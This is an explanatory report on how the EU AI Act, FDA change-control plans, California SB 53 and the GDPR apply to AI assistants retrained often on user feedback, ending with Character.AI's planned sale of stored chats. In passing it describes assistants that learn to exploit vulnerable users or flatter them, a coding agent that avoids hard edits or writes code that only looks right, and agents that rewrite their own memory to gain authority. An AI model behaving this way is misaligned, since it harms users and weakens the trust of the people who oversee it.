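| Not exploiting certain vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm (Article 5) | Since February 2025 | Since February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious (Article 50) | Since August 2026 | Since August 2026 |
| Documenting the underlying general-purpose model (Article 53) | Since August 2025, for the model's provider | The same, if it uses such a model |
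| Assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents (Article 55) | Since August 2025, for providers of the most capable models | The same, if it uses such a model |
| Controlling feedback loops (Article 15) | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Repeating the assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

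The amended Act postpones the rules that make a system high-risk. It doesn't postpone Articles 43, 72 and 73 by name, but in practice they have nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

Article 5 matters most for an assistant that has learned to exploit vulnerable users. It bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend that effect, so it couldn't defend itself just by showing that the assistant learned to exploit users from thumbs ratings. But loneliness and dependence on a chatbot aren't listed, so a regulator would have to connect them to a vulnerability that is.

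A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't keep an assistant out of the high-risk group if the provider's own examples promote high-risk uses. The legal newsletter datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's purpose.

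A customer can also turn a general assistant into a high-risk system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that uses a general assistant to build a tool that filters job applicants. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. It is less clear whether this applies when a company gives all its staff an assistant and some HR staff use it to summarise CVs.

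It's also unclear when showing a new version of a general-purpose model to a few users in an A/B test counts as releasing it. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems can use a regulated procedure for real-world tests, but Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

### When an update requires a new assessment

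Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider has to show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

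Take a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in shops. In Schnurr's example, the shop's HR department starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. This is probably a substantial modification, because the tool has a new purpose and new data that nobody assessed. Schnurr's other examples are harder to classify:

- The HR department retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly changes its accuracy for some groups.
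- It lowers the score that an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer one.

The definition refers to changes to the system, so updates other than retraining can count. Schnurr lists training on new human feedback as a change that may alter a system's risks, alongside new tools, different safety filters and system prompts that unlock new abilities. By the same reasoning, an agent that rewrites its own memory or skills could modify a high-risk system without any action by the provider.

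Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

The Act doesn't define "continue to learn". Schnurr connects the phrase with online learning from users or the environment. A company that retrains in batches and releases a new checkpoint every five hours might argue that each checkpoint is a planned update to a fixed system. That argument would make little difference to whether the system needs a new assessment, because the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes. It could matter more for the duty to control feedback loops, which applies only to systems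 that continue to learn.

In most of the listed areas, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it both writes the list of planned changes and judges whether the list is good enough. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment allows more updates, but the provider then has to show that the system would stay compliant across all of them.

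Even a planned update can cause problems in other systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. A company whose assistant supplies answers to other systems should tell the operators of those systems about such updates, even if its own tests show an improvement.

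Official guidance is still limited. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of planned guidelines, which includes one on substantial modification. Schnurr described these guidelines as forthcoming in June 2026 and suggested including examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software does. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and both companies supported or contributed to the project.

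High-risk systems already on the market before the new rules start are also exempt, unless their design changes significantly after that date or public authorities use them. A recital in the Act, which explains how to interpret it, equates "significant" changes with substantial modifications. A provider that updates such a system every day would therefore need a record of its design on the starting date to show how much the system has changed since.

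### Feedback loops, monitoring and incidents

Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any feedback loops that remain.

Suppose a hiring tool ranks graduates of one university slightly too high. Busy recruiters mostly interview the people at the top of the list, and each interview is recorded as a sign that the ranking was correct. Retraining on this data makes the tool favour that university more. The provider could break this feedback loop by sometimes randomising the order, or by training the tool on how people perform after they are hired. The Act doesn't specify a method or a limit on how much bias may remain.

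This rule doesn't cover all feedback loops. A sycophantic general assistant can shape its own feedback in the same way, but Article 15(4) applies to it only if it is high-risk.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems for as long as they are in use, following a written plan. One reason, according to Recital 155, is to deal faster with risks from systems that continue to learn. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules start.

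Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health or violations of fundamental rights. They must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or probably did, and usually no later than 15 days after they learn of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, the report usually goes to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

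The rules on investigating an incident could conflict with a quick rollback. A provider must immediately correct a system that breaks the rules, but during an investigation it must notify the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A company that replaces checkpoints every five hours could destroy the evidence by following its normal schedule. It should save the faulty checkpoint with its prompts, tools and memories, notify the authorities, and then restore the earlier version.

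The documentation rules also suit systems that are updated less often. Responsible staff have to date and sign test reports, including those on changes planned in advance, and the provider has to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A system with 1,750 updates a year could produce 17,500 reports in that time.

### What the FDA allows medical AI to change

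The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let it approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

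| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example: software that looks for lung disease in X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the software to work with two more makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | Use new X-rays that specialists have labelled; release only if the software still finds at least 92% of cases |
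| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together, and how the protocol controls them | Check that retraining for new scanners doesn't reduce accuracy on old ones |

The guidance recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may include better accuracy, new types of input and some limited changes to how people use the device. The plan should also state whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital's copy will adapt separately.

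A manufacturer can't use the plan to change a device's intended use, for example by making the X-ray software recommend treatments. The plan also doesn't cover a version that fails the agreed tests or that the manufacturer trained in a different way. Such a change may need a new submission, and a significant change to the plan itself generally does.

The main difference from the EU's rules is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas in most of the EU's listed high-risk areas the provider checks its own. FDA review gives manufacturers more certainty and makes it harder for them to set weak limits, but it takes time and depends on the regulator having enough experts.

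### A change plan for an assistant with several updates a day

General assistants don't normally need FDA approval, but a company could use the same type of plan voluntarily. For a coding agent like Composer, the description could allow retraining on whether its edits remain in the code and whether users send dissatisfied replies, with a fixed weight for each signal. The protocol could require every checkpoint to score within two points of a fixed reference on programming tests. The impact assessment would have to cover the risk that the agent avoids difficult edits or writes code that only looks right. Adding a new signal, such as thumbs ratings, would fall outside the plan.

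This works reasonably well for a coding agent because a computer can check much of its work. It works less well for a general assistant, which has no single intended use. Testers can't collect every type of conversation in which someone might ask for advice, as they can collect X-rays from each type of scanner. There is often no agreed correct answer to test against. If the plan used user approval instead, the April 2025 ChatGPT update might have passed.

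Frequent updates also make mistakes by the tests much more important. Suppose 2% of updates are harmful and the tests catch 95% of those:

harmful updates released per year = updates per year × 0.02 × 0.05

A medical device updated twice a year would receive a harmful update about once every 500 years, while an assistant updated 1,750 times a year would receive one about every seven months. For the assistant to match the device's rate, its tests could miss only about 1 in 17,500 harmful updates, instead of 1 in 20. This comparison is simplified, because smaller updates are less likely to be harmful on their own, although their effects can still add up.

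Memory is even harder to fit into the plan because each user's assistant changes separately. The plan could only set rules for what agents may store, such as a ban on notes that give an agent more authority.

### Updates to general-purpose and frontier models

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which providers can build into many different products. A provider has to keep the model's technical documentation up to date, including its training, testing and evaluation results. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the provider also has to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These rules have no equivalent of the "substantial modification" that requires a high-risk system to be assessed again.

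In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats later training by the original provider as part of the same model's life. A company that retrains its own model on users' heart reactions therefore has to update its documentation but doesn't have to treat the result as a new model. Providers that signed the EU's code of practice have also agreed to update their safety reports if a change seriously undermines their reasons for accepting a model's risks.

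A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Its duties then cover only its own modification. Training on user feedback will rarely come close to that threshold. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and each token takes the same amount of computing, another company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to become a provider. Training on a billion tokens of conversations would take a five-thousandth of that computing, yet it could still make the model noticeably more sycophantic.

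California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

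SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to need a report. A developer could set a high threshold, but it would have to publish that threshold and follow it. A useful threshold would apply to the total change since the last report, because a developer that judged each five-hour update separately might never publish another report.

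SB 53 also targets much larger dangers than most side effects of user feedback. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A popular update that flatters millions of people would probably not count as a critical safety incident, even if many of them made worse decisions because of it.

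### Permission to learn from conversations

The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in place. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to use personal data, and training on conversations is a separate use from responding to users. The usual options are consent and legitimate interests.

Consent means the user freely agrees to a specific use and can withdraw later. To rely on legitimate interests, the company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's interests and rights don't outweigh that aim. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, accepted that legitimate interests can support AI training. It said one factor is whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data. Users also have the right to object.

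A company's case for relying on legitimate interests is strongest when the signal reveals little about the person. Whether a developer kept an edit may reveal almost nothing about their private life, but a complaint about medical advice can reveal an illness. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, and legitimate interests alone aren't enough to use it. The company would usually need explicit consent or would have to remove such conversations. Automatic filters will miss some of these conversations, and users often mention other people who haven't consented.

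Many users see these rules as a setting in the product. The table shows the main terms for consumer accounts at the end of 2025. Companies often revise these terms, and business customers usually have separate contracts that rule out training unless the customer agrees.

| Product | How users opt out | What the company may still use or keep |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | The whole conversation, if the user gives an answer a thumbs up or down |
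| Claude | Turn off the model improvement setting | Conversations flagged for safety review and feedback that users send |
| Gemini | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Chats that human reviewers have already seen, for up to three years |
| Cursor | Turn on Privacy Mode | Data that it needs to provide the service |

A ChatGPT user who has opted out of training might click thumbs down to report a mistake without realising that ratings are an exception and OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation. A short notice beside the button would solve this, although fewer people might click it.

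Opt-outs also change the training data. If lawyers and doctors opt out more often than students, students will be overrepresented in the feedback used to train the reward model. Companies should compare the people who allow training with those who don't before treating the remaining feedback as typical. They should use no more information than the comparison needs.

### Deletion after training

Deleting a conversation removes the stored text but not its effect on models already trained on it. Anthropic, for example, leaves a conversation out of future training after a user deletes it or opts out, but doesn't undo training that has finished or is under way. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a chat deleted after 30 days could already have influenced 144 checkpoints.

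If each new checkpoint starts from the last one, some of the conversation's influence may continue indefinitely. As with a bad signal, removing it reliably means retraining from an earlier checkpoint, which nobody will do for a single request on a large model. Companies can reduce the problem by waiting a few weeks before training on a conversation, so that users have time to change their minds. They can also occasionally retrain from an older checkpoint on the data they still have permission to use.

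According to an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, a model trained on personal data may not count as anonymous if someone could extract the data with reasonable effort. The GDPR may then apply to the model itself. If a company trained a model unlawfully, authorities can order corrective measures, which may include deleting the model. In the US, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed with the Federal Trade Commission in 2022 to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

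A court can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, during a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order to keep new conversations ended that September. A company can avoid some of this exposure by keeping less data, for example by storing only the rating and a short description of the fault instead of the whole transcript.

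### Character.AI and the sale of stored chats

Character.AI's users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, and may talk to the same character for months. The company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, that archive became something it could sell.

In late November, 42 attorneys general challenged the planned auction in court. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Some chats concerned self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. They were linked to users' profiles and internet addresses, and to risk scores the company had given users it had flagged.

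The attorneys general objected that Character.AI had told users it wouldn't sell their personal information. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the only bidder disclosed at that point had been set up the day before Character.AI picked it.

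The auction was set for 1 December. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, urged the court to change the auction's terms. Excluding minors' accounts would meet one of the main objections, but it couldn't protect children who had registered as adults, and adults' chats would still be in the sale.

The chats may also have value as training data. Kentucky, one of the states in the coalition, had already sued Character.AI over an earlier use of them. According to the law firm FKKS, the complaint accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its language model. A court would still have to test that allegation, but a new owner could face the same question if it wanted to train on conversations that people had before it existed.

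US bankruptcy law gives users some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data, a sale that breaks the policy needs court approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed. But the court decides case by case, and users may learn of the sale only when it is almost complete.

Character.AI's risk scores may have helped it respond to people in danger, but the proposed sale would also have revealed to a buyer which users the company had flagged. A company that needs such scores to protect vulnerable users should store them separately from names and chats, and delete them on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on who owns the company.
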